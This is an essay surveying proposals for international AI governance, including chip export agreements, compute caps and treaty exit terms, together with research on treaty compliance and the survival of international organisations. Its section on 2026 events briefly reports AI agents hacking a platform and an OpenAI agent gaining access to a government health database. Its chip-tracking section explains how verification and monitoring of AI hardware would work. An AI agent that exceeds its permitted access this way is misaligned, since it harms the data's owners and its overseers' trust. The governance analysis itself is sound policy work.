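Another proposed body, the International AI Organisation, would certify countries instead of inspecting companies. The proposal borrows from the Financial Action Task Force, which assesses how well countries' laws stop money laundering. A certifier needs fewer inspectors but has to trust each government to police its own companies.

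### Control through chips

Countries can easily ignore a standard if there is no penalty for doing so, so Belfield also proposes a Secure Chips Agreement. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets members export nuclear material to non-nuclear states only under IAEA safeguards. Similarly, members of the chip agreement would refuse to export large numbers of the most advanced AI chips to any country that did not meet the AI agency's standards.

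The supply chain makes controlling advanced AI chips more practical than it sounds. Many steps in making these chips depend on one to three companies, while goods on the nuclear suppliers' control list have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. The chip companies are mainly in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. A registry could begin with reports from just six firms, including the designer Nvidia and the manufacturer TSMC. Advanced chips also go out of date within a few years, so a country cannot avoid the controls by stockpiling chips.

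Members would then need to know where the chips go. One method is for a trusted server to send a chip a signed request and time the reply. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres away, because signals cannot travel faster than light. A chip that is supposed to be near Frankfurt but never replies that quickly to a nearby server either has moved or has a poor connection, and an inspector can check in person.

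Like the trade limits in the ozone treaty, the agreement would give outsiders a reason to join, but only while they could not buy chips elsewhere. The United States has restricted chip sales to China since October 2022. Even so, American models lead Chinese ones by only about seven months, according to an estimate in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026). Belfield wrote in 2024 that the controls had enough bipartisan support to last for the foreseeable future. They have lasted, but less steadily than he expected. The Trump administration declined to enforce wider rules that it inherited in January 2025, and that December the president said he would let Nvidia sell one of its stronger chips to approved Chinese customers.

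### A joint project

Under a third proposal, states would build frontier AI together. In Belfield's version, the United States would form a partnership with allies and companies. The partnership would start with a pilot, grow if the pilot went well, absorb the remaining private projects and only then seek agreements with adversaries. Training would take place at a few heavily guarded sites.

A single AI project would make cheating easier to spot, as the Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946 would have done, because any other large training run would be a violation. It would also remove the race between companies, which say they would spend more time on safety if their rivals did.

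The international physics laboratory CERN is the usual model for an international AI project, but it publishes its results and does no military work. ITER, the experimental fusion reactor in France, is a better precedent for cooperation between rivals because its members include the United States, China and Russia. They signed the agreement in 2006, but the reactor is still not running. Nobody has feared, either, that a partner would use fusion to dominate the rest. Finke notes that a successful AI project could become powerful compared with any single member, so states may be reluctant to create it. A project of American allies alone would do nothing to stop a race with China and might speed it up.

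### A cap on training and how to end it

The most direct proposals limit how much computation anyone may use to train a model, measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation*, the threshold for extra scrutiny is 10²⁶ FLOP. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* describes a "pause button" that would work through hardware (chips built not to join a large cluster), tracking (registries and checks on buyers) and law (licences, export controls and production quotas). Al Ramiah and colleagues compare it with taxation, where the law defines what people owe, employers withhold it in advance and auditors look for cheating later. If any one of the three is missing, the other two stop working.

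A fixed cap on training compute would not stop AI from improving, because better methods get more out of each FLOP. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts the gain at about sixfold a year. At that rate, the gain over five years would be almost 8,000-fold. A training run at a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP would then match one that used about 8 × 10²⁹ FLOP today, which is more than the largest run that Belfield thought possible by 2030. To hold capabilities steady, members would have to lower the cap sixfold every year, to about 10²² FLOP after five years. One Nvidia H100, a chip introduced in 2022, can perform that much computation in roughly a year, and sixteen can do it in a few weeks, so inspectors would have to find hardware that could fit in a cupboard.

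Researchers need computation for their experiments, so a cap would probably slow the search for better methods and make the true figures less extreme. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that experts lower the cap whenever a model matches an older one with less computation. The hypothetical superintelligence treaty from the first section goes further and would also restrict research on more efficient methods.

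Finke asks how such an agreement should end, which matters because states are wary of promises they can't get out of. He assumes that the NATO countries and China have signed and that no member can switch off another's chips. His proposed terms are:

- The cap lasts five years, during which a new organisation proposes conditions for raising it. These must cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society.
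- If members cannot agree on the conditions by then, they may extend the cap for two years or let it end.
- Any member can leave after extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

The notice period is based on how long it takes to build a frontier data centre, which the fastest builders have done in about four months. If an outsider bought enough chips and started building, members could therefore resume work before it caught up. Among older treaties, New START required three months' notice, START six months, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 two years. Japan gave notice under the Washington treaty in 1934.

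None of the treaties Finke surveyed sets conditions for ending the whole treaty, so nobody has practised writing such a clause. The conditions he considers all have weaknesses. A panel of experts may disagree with the governments that appointed it. If the end date is fixed, companies can have their next model ready for it. If the cap ends after a period without AI accidents, anyone who wants to keep it has a reason to cause one. People also count accidents differently. Finke cites a database with 370 incidents in 2025, while World Internet Conference uses one with more than 7,900 in 2024.

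His own terms also have a gap, because a member that wants the cap to end can refuse every proposed condition, vote against the extension and wait. In the weapons talks, too, a government that wants no limits can block them just by refusing to agree. Finke suggests that a chosen group of members could decide instead, but the United States and China would both insist on being in it.

### What the laboratories' leaders want

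In autumn 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies began asking for limits themselves. On 30 November, Dario Amodei of Anthropic announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed training its next large model by at least six weeks. It will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, which they could raise only after showing adequate safeguards. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they would measure progress by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, with lower figures being better. A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity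 of 10.

A limit on perplexity would avoid the main weakness of a limit on computation, because it measures the model rather than the computation used to train it. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work together, but argued that the measure is easy to game, misses much of what makes models capable, and would push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error. He also disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, which would have put them below the threshold in Belfield's plan.

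These statements suggest that the companies see an assurance problem, in which each would slow down if it expected the others to. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had said in January 2026 that they favoured a slower pace but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. A six-week delay is better evidence than such statements because it costs money. Companies cannot do much more by themselves, because rivals that agree to limit what they produce may break American competition law and Chinese companies have not joined in.

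### Who has practised what

The first table compares the existing bodies with the proposed ones.

| | Status | United States and China | What it can check | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | Four since 2023 | Both attend | Nothing | Nothing |
| Network of institutes | Since 2024 | United States only | Models that companies hand over | Nothing |
| UN scientific panel | Since February 2026 | Experts from both | Available evidence | Nothing |
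| UN Global Dialogue | First session July 2026 | Open to both | Nothing | Nothing |
| US-China incident channel | Agreed September 2026 | Both | What the other side reports | Nothing |
| International AI Agency | Proposed | Probably without China at first | Company policies, chips, data centres | Little by itself |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Proposed | China outside unless it accepts inspection | Sales and location of chips | Can withhold chips |
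| Joint project | Proposed | United States first, perhaps China later | Its own training runs | Can refuse access to its models |
| Cap on training | Proposed | Needs both | Large training runs | Depends on members' sanctions |

The second table takes the four functions that each proposal needs and gives the nearest practice so far.

| | Shared risk assessment | Verification | Enforcement | Participation by the United States and China |
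|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection agency | Joint tests by the institutes | IAEA visits to nuclear plants; nobody has inspected data centres for a treaty | IAEA reports to the Security Council | Both belong to the IAEA |
| Chip agreement | Financial Action Task Force reviews of national laws | Export officials tracing smuggled chips | American and allied export controls | They have practised on opposite sides |
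| Joint project | Companies judge their own models | Security at national weapons laboratories | None | ITER |
| Cap on training | Bengio's report and the UN panel | None at this scale | UN sanctions in other fields | The incident channel, barely begun |

Existing AI bodies have practised assessing risk far more than anything else, and this function requires the least of governments. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has assessed risk well for more than thirty years, but emissions grew over that time. Bodies that deal with other subjects have most of the experience in verification and enforcement, and the value of that experience for AI depends on how much of an inspector's skill in inspecting uranium applies to chips.

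Companies complicate matters further, because diplomats mostly practise with other diplomats. Chesterman argues that a few private firms now make the most important decisions about frontier AI, including what to build and when to release it. In the Global Digital Compact, states commit to following international law but only call on technology companies to respect it. States can still control markets, chips and the firms themselves. The EU, for example, can fine the makers of large models under its AI Act.

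### The pace of AI and the pace of institutions

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks they can complete by how long each would take a skilled person. The tasks are mostly in software. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (20 November 2026) that the length of task a model completes half the time is doubling about every 3.6 months. That length was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours.

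Task length doubles every 3.6 months, so over t months it grows by a factor of 2^(t/3.6). The table shows this growth over some diplomatic intervals.

| Interval | Months | Growth in task length at METR's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to leave Finke's agreement | 4 | 2 times |
| First UN Global Dialogue to the second | 10 | 7 times |
| Negotiating New START | 12 | 10 times |
| Global Digital Compact to the first Dialogue | 22 | 70 times |
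| Finke's five-year cap, if it had no effect | 60 | 100,000 times |

The last row is not a reliable forecast, because it implies tasks that would take a person more than a thousand working years, and the trend will surely bend or lose its meaning before then. The middle rows are more sobering because they require the trend to last only another year or two. Delegates who prepare for the second Dialogue by studying the models available at the first will be describing systems that no longer matter much.

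Belfield wrote that the institutions he proposed might take years or decades. His precedent for patience is the IAEA, which took thirteen years from its founding to agree on its standard form of inspection. That pace is tolerable if AGI is decades away, but if it is only a few years away, this kind of practice will be too slow to prepare the world for it.

Copying an existing text can save much of the time spent negotiating, as it did for New START. Two governments can also agree faster than 193, and the incident channel took weeks of public discussion while the UN's bodies took years. Chesterman, citing the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, notes that AI itself might help with monitoring. But a shortage of analysts has never been the main reason governments delayed the political decision to accept inspectors.

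The other answer is to reverse the order of the ozone treaties. Finke wants firm limits first and research afterwards, because AI moves much faster than ozone loss did. Even a moderately effective cap would slow the growth shown in the table and give slower institutions time to form. This conflicts with the idea of starting small, because the first step would be among the hardest.

### Waiting for a crisis

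Chesterman thinks major change in global institutions requires a crisis. The First World War led to the League of Nations, the Second World War led to the United Nations, and he traces the IAEA to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. On this view, practice on smaller problems in calm times matters little, because governments will not give up anything important until they are frightened.

The examples are real, but they omit crises that were followed by little action. The Baruch Plan also came after Hiroshima and failed, and the IAEA opened twelve years after the bombing. COVID-19 killed millions, and the pandemic treaty that followed still lacks an annex. Chesterman also cites the ozone treaty as a case of swift action, but that treaty was prompted partly by the alarming discovery of the ozone hole over Antarctica, and hardly by a catastrophe.

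The events of 2026 are a small test of his claim. AI agents hacked a major platform in July, and in September Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had gained access to a government health statistics database. AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches at that month's General Assembly, up from five in 2022. A Security Council briefing and the incident channel followed, but nobody gained new powers. Perhaps the incidents were too mild. A worse one might move governments further, but it is hard to count on an AI accident that is bad enough to persuade them and still leaves them able to act.

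Crisis and practice can work together. After SARS, governments finished health regulations that they had been drafting for eight years. If a serious AI accident made leaders willing to act for a few months, they would probably use whatever was already available. In late 2026, that means voluntary tests, some detailed academic plans and a telephone line.

### Whether stopping is easier than it looks

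Most of these plans assume that AI development will continue and that someone must build institutions to make it safe. Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, questioned this in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She thought that people concerned about the danger had dismissed slowing down as impossible without examining the option.

She argues from history that societies have held back many technologies that seemed valuable, including human cloning, geoengineering, nuclear power and some kinds of genetic engineering. They often did so without a treaty, because researchers, regulators or the public disliked the risk. Her argument about incentives resembles the one in *The Manhattan Trap*. If an uncontrollable AI would kill its builders too, a country that understands this has no reason to want to build it first. Slowing down would then need much less global coordination than people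 imagine, and would depend more on better understanding of the danger, which ordinary persuasion can supply.

If Grace is right, states need less practice than the other proposals imply. An agency would also have less to do under a halt than under a system for safe development. Its inspectors would only have to find large training runs, whereas permitting only safe models requires someone to tell which models are safe, and no one can yet do that reliably.

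Her precedents are too weak to support the argument. Few of those technologies had hundreds of billions of dollars behind them, more than a billion users or the interest of several armies. Nuclear power is the nearest match in scale, and some countries kept building it while others stopped. The point about incentives also depends on leaders believing that loss of control is likely. A government that puts the chance at 5% may still prefer to race. Halting training is also harder to check than it first appears, because data centres would keep running existing models for customers. Much of the training in reinforcement learning consists of running the model, so training and serving customers can look alike from outside.

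Anthropic's delay modestly supports Grace's argument, since one company paused without a treaty, an inspector or a crisis. It also shows how little one company can do. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days.

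## What studies of many treaties and organisations find

Famous cases are a poor guide to what usually happens. People write books about the ozone treaty because it worked unusually well, and about the Baruch Plan because so much depended on it. Governments have made more than 250,000 treaties, according to Poirier and Hoffman in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, and historians have studied few of them. Researchers who compare many agreements at once lose most of the detail, but they can estimate how often agreements succeed.

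### What high compliance shows

States keep most of the agreements they make, usually without the threat of punishment. In the early 1990s, several scholars concluded from this that enforcement matters little and that cooperation could go much further without it. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) agreed that states mostly comply but did not accept that conclusion.

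They imagine a school board member who counts the wrong notes at concerts in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by 75%. Both orchestras make very few mistakes, so she decides that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestra that rehearses less may have switched to easier music. Governments also choose what to promise, and they rarely spend years negotiating an agreement they expect to break, so a long record of compliance may only show that the promises were easy to keep.

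To interpret such a record, we need to know how deep the agreements were, meaning how far they made states depart from what they would have done anyway. By this standard, the early missile treaties were shallow. SALT I froze launchers when the United States was not building any, and SALT II would have let the number of nuclear weapons grow by 50–70%. Downs and colleagues count the INF Treaty and START as deeper, but are unsure how much credit the treaties deserve, because the baseline is the behaviour of a Soviet system that soon ceased to exist.

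As in the repeated free-rider games of the first section, deeper agreements are harder to enforce if the gain from cheating grows faster than the agreement's value. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two states each promise to cut their tariffs by x%, and the agreement is worth x points a year to each. A state that ignores it for one year gains an extra x²/10 points, because deeper cuts hurt more of its own industries. If the other state then stops cooperating for k years, the cheating state loses kx points. To cancel the gain from cheating, kx must be at least x²/10, so the other state must stop cooperating for at least x/10 years.

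| Promised cut | Value of the agreement per year | Extra gain from a year of cheating | Years of retaliation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 20% | 20 | 40 | 2 |
| 40% | 40 | 160 | 4 |

The last column is based on the assumption that states care about future years as much as the present one. If each year counts only 80% as much as the year before, a state that cheats loses only 4x (0.8 + 0.64 + … = 4), even if the retaliation is permanent. No threat of retaliation could then sustain a cut deeper than 40%.

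The model in the 1996 paper gives a similar result. In it, tariffs start at 100% and states discount the future at 5% per period. Sustaining a 5% cut requires the threat of two periods of retaliation, and even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

World trade rules are the best example of an agreement that deepened over decades, and their enforcement became stronger too. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a state that lost a case could block the ruling, and members formally used sanctions only once. The World Trade Organization (WTO), which replaced GATT in 1995, made rulings binding unless every member voted to reject them. Downs and colleagues doubt that governments would have accepted the deeper trade rules of that time without this change. They see the same pattern in Europe, where governments strengthened their common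 court as they integrated further.

Stronger enforcement can also break down. In December 2019 the WTO's appeals body no longer had enough judges to hear new cases, because the United States had blocked appointments. Half a century of practice had helped build the system, but it still needed the consent of its most powerful member.

### Incapacity and unclear rules

The lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes led what Downs and colleagues call the managerial school. In *On compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue that nobody can establish empirically whether states generally keep their agreements. They think most breaches are not deliberate but happen because treaties are often ambiguous, some governments lack the money or officials to carry them out, and economies change in ways no one can control. They recommend technical and financial help, better ways to settle disputes and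 more openness about what each state is doing. They warn that retaliating over a merely technical breach can set off a long series of reprisals.

This account is much more favourable to the claim that practice helps. States that work together can train officials, clarify vague wording and learn what to expect of each other, which removes the main obstacles if most breaches come from incapacity and confusion. But if the main obstacle is the temptation to cheat, practice helps only when it also leads states to build some means of enforcement.

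Both sides have good examples. Many states that missed the 2012 deadline for building the laboratories required by the health regulations could not afford them. But Downs and colleagues point to the Washington Naval Treaty, under which the United States and Japan, two of the world's most capable naval powers, built ships over the agreed limits. The American carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* were closer to 36,000 tons than the permitted 33,000. Japan cheated more systematically, and neither a shortage of officials nor an unclear definition of a ton explains why.

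Oil tankers are harder to classify. From 1954 governments limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but for more than twenty years discharges were at least three times the legal limit. In 1978 governments began to require separate tanks for ballast water instead. Compliance was almost perfect, even though the tanks cost money and took up cargo space. Inspectors could easily see whether a ship had the tanks, which supports the managerial school's emphasis on clear rules and openness. Ports could also detain a ship without the right certificate, costing its operator about $20,000 a day, which supports the case for enforcement.

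The two schools may partly be describing different agreements. When an agreement requires little, nobody gains much by cheating, so most breaches are accidental. A scholar who studies many such agreements will correctly conclude this, but their advice may still be wrong for an agreement that requires more.

Downs and colleagues also concede that, in their view, changes in technology, prices, domestic politics and ideas have produced more cooperation than all enforcement and dispute settlement combined. This weakens the case for both enforcement and practice. Such changes can make a promise easier to keep, as new refrigerants did for the ozone treaty. But governments know much less about how to bring about these changes than about how to punish a country that cheats.

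### Whether treaties achieve their aims

A state can comply with a treaty that achieves nothing, so Steven Hoffman and colleagues looked at results rather than compliance in a 2022 study in the journal PNAS. Over ten years they went through 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative evaluations of treaties, according to Hoffman's account for Democracy Without Borders. Only about 82 of these gave enough detail to combine statistically, according to an interview in Nautilus. The analysis covered 53 treaties.

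Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian problems, maritime matters and security showed no significant effect in the intended direction. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, and child labour increased after it. Poirier and Hoffman, two of the researchers, suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing they will face few consequences for ignoring them.

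The researchers also compared four features of some treaties outside trade and finance: enforcement, complaint procedures, oversight and transparency. Only enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, seemed to improve results. This supports Downs and colleagues more than the managerial school. It may also help explain why trade treaties succeed, because a state that loses sales when another raises its tariffs has a reason to retaliate and an easy way to do it. Governments usually lack both when another government mistreats its own citizens.

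Treaties negotiated by more states tended to have weaker effects, perhaps because negotiators weakened the text to satisfy everyone. The evidence for this is only suggestive, but large groups had similar trouble in laboratory experiments.

A category of treaties can have "no significant effect" on average even if some of them work. Environmental treaties, for example, include the ozone agreements as well as many that achieved little. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that some fields lack rigorous studies. The finding on transparency is also weaker evidence against arms inspections than it may seem, since a government's report on itself is very different from an inspection of a factory by foreign inspectors.

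Another difficulty is that states choose which treaties to join. Hoffman's team found larger effects at signing than when a treaty later came into force. Poirier and Hoffman think negotiating and signing may themselves influence governments. But governments may also sign after they have already decided to change, in which case the treaty gets credit for an earlier decision.

Political scientists had argued over this problem in 2005, when they debated an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting payments for trade. Jana von Stein argued that the states accepting the rule were largely those already inclined to follow it. In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, Simmons and Hopkins (2005) agreed that such selection is a problem but replied that a treaty can both attract willing states and constrain them afterwards. They also disputed von Stein's statistical method, which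 relied on strong assumptions. A treaty may therefore have a real effect even when willing states join first, but the size of that effect is very hard to estimate.

### Organisations that die or idle

If practice builds up in organisations, how long they last matters. In *After Hegemony*, Keohane expected them to be durable because states find it easier to maintain an existing institution than to create a new one. Once an institution exists, adding another problem to its work also takes less effort. This is one of the clearest theoretical reasons to expect transfer.

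*Death of international organizations*, by Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018), gives reason for caution. It covers 561 organisations that governments founded between 1815 and 2005, each with at least three member states, a headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets. By 2015, 218 of them, or 39%, no longer existed. Those 218 had lasted 23 years on average, and about half had lasted no more than twenty. The average leaves out the organisations that still exist, so it does not estimate how long a new one will last. Of the 24 organisations founded before 1900, 11 were still operating in 2015.

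When an organisation ends, what its staff learned is not always lost. Successors replaced 61 of the 218 organisations, including the League of Nations, and another 40 merged with or joined other bodies, so nearly half handed on at least some of their work. Members formally dissolved 58 more, and 48 gradually stopped operating. Four ended when their founding treaties expired, including the European Coal and Steel Community in 2002, long after the common market had superseded it.

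Security organisations ended more often than average, mostly during wars and other upheavals, and usually nothing replaced them. Technical and scientific bodies were much less likely to end, and those that did often had successors. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni also finds that organisations with worldwide membership or several functions survived better, probably because they could shift to other work when they had trouble with one task or region. Practice therefore seems to last longest in technical work, while states are more likely to lose what they have built for security, and to lose it during conflicts, when they need it most.

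Some organisations survive without doing much. Gray (2018) calls these zombies in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, which covers 70 organisations from the period 1948 to 2013 that aimed to free trade among their members. About 52% were alive, 38% were zombies and 10% were dead. The death rate is lower than Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's partly because Gray looked only at economic organisations and used a different test of death, based on whether a standard yearbook listed an organisation as active.

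To identify zombies, Gray estimated how much each organisation's members should trade, given the size of their economies, the distance between them and ties such as a common language. Gray counted an organisation as a zombie if it still existed but its members traded less than this. The test is rather crude, because an organisation might raise trade from very low to fairly low and still fail, while another might pass because its members would have traded heavily anyway.

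Gray thinks organisations keep functioning when they can attract good staff and let them act independently. The Caribbean trade body CARICOM put its headquarters in Georgetown, Guyana, when the country was relatively prosperous. As Guyana became poorer and the city more violent, the organisation struggled to fill senior posts, and some of its most committed officials stayed on past retirement age. An organisation can therefore keep its offices and legal powers but lose the experienced people who could apply what they have learned to new problems.

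The west African organisation ECOWAS, founded in 1975, never achieved much on trade, but it intervened in Liberia's civil war in 1990 and later became widely respected for peacekeeping. The practice was not worthless, because its members were able to use an organisation built for trade for a harder task. In a later policy brief for the United Nations University, Gray lists change separately from stagnation, and "change" describes ECOWAS better than "zombie" does.

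### Copied treaty text

Copied text is the easiest form of carry-over to measure. In *Are the Contents of International Treaties Copied-and-Pasted?*, Allee and Elsig (2015) compared 211 trade agreements between two parties, signed from 1954 to 2009. They used software to look for runs of at least five words that each agreement shared with an earlier agreement, making 22,351 comparisons in all.

The median agreement took 69% of its text from a single earlier agreement. Albania's 2003 treaties with Bosnia and Herzegovina and with Moldova were 99% identical. Stricter rules for what counts as a match lowered the overlap by at most ten percentage points. Negotiators do not always copy carefully. Canada's 2008 agreement with Peru contains lists headed "Schedule of Colombia", a country Canada was negotiating with at about the same time.

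Governments that copied heavily nearly always reused one of their own treaties. According to the abstract of the published version, given in Marginal Revolution's *Are the Contents of International Treaties Copied and Pasted?* (2019), copying was most common among governments with little capacity and among powerful states that wanted to spread their preferred rules. Peacock, Milewicz and Snidal's *Boilerplate in International Trade Agreements* (2019) studied 348 trade agreements and concluded that states reuse standard text mainly for efficiency rather than to gain an advantage over each other.

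At least in trade, negotiators clearly reuse earlier treaties as templates, but copying most of a text does not necessarily make agreement quick. The United States took more than three years to conclude its 2007 agreement with Panama, although it had already signed many similar ones. The parts that negotiators cannot copy, such as which farm products to protect, may take most of the time. Copied text can also commit a government to more than it realises. Allee and Elsig give the example of investment treaties, whose standard clauses let foreign companies bring claims against governments and have had major effects on the states that signed them.

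### Whether earlier agreements lead to deeper ones

None of these studies directly tests whether states make deeper agreements because they made shallower ones first. A study by Jo and Namgung (2012), cited by Allee and Elsig, comes closer, finding that states whose past trade agreements included legal procedures for settling disputes were more likely to include them in later ones. Such procedures make an agreement easier to enforce, so practice may have led to deeper agreements. Alternatively, some governments may always have liked legal procedures and put them in every treaty they sign.

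States that were already friendly create a similar problem, because they are more likely to sign both small and large agreements. Suppose there are 100 friendly pairs of states and 100 hostile pairs. Of the friendly pairs, 80% sign a small agreement and 50% later sign a large one. Of the hostile pairs, 20% sign a small agreement and 10% later sign a large one. Within each group, signing the small agreement has no effect on the chance of signing the large one. Of the 100 pairs with a small agreement, 42 later sign a large one, compared with 18 of the 100 pairs without. Practice would appear to more than double the chance of a large agreement even though it had no effect.

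None of the studies described here compares equally friendly pairs of states with and without a smaller agreement. The studies provide much stronger evidence about what lasts, such as treaty text and technical bodies, than about whether these help states accept deeper commitments.
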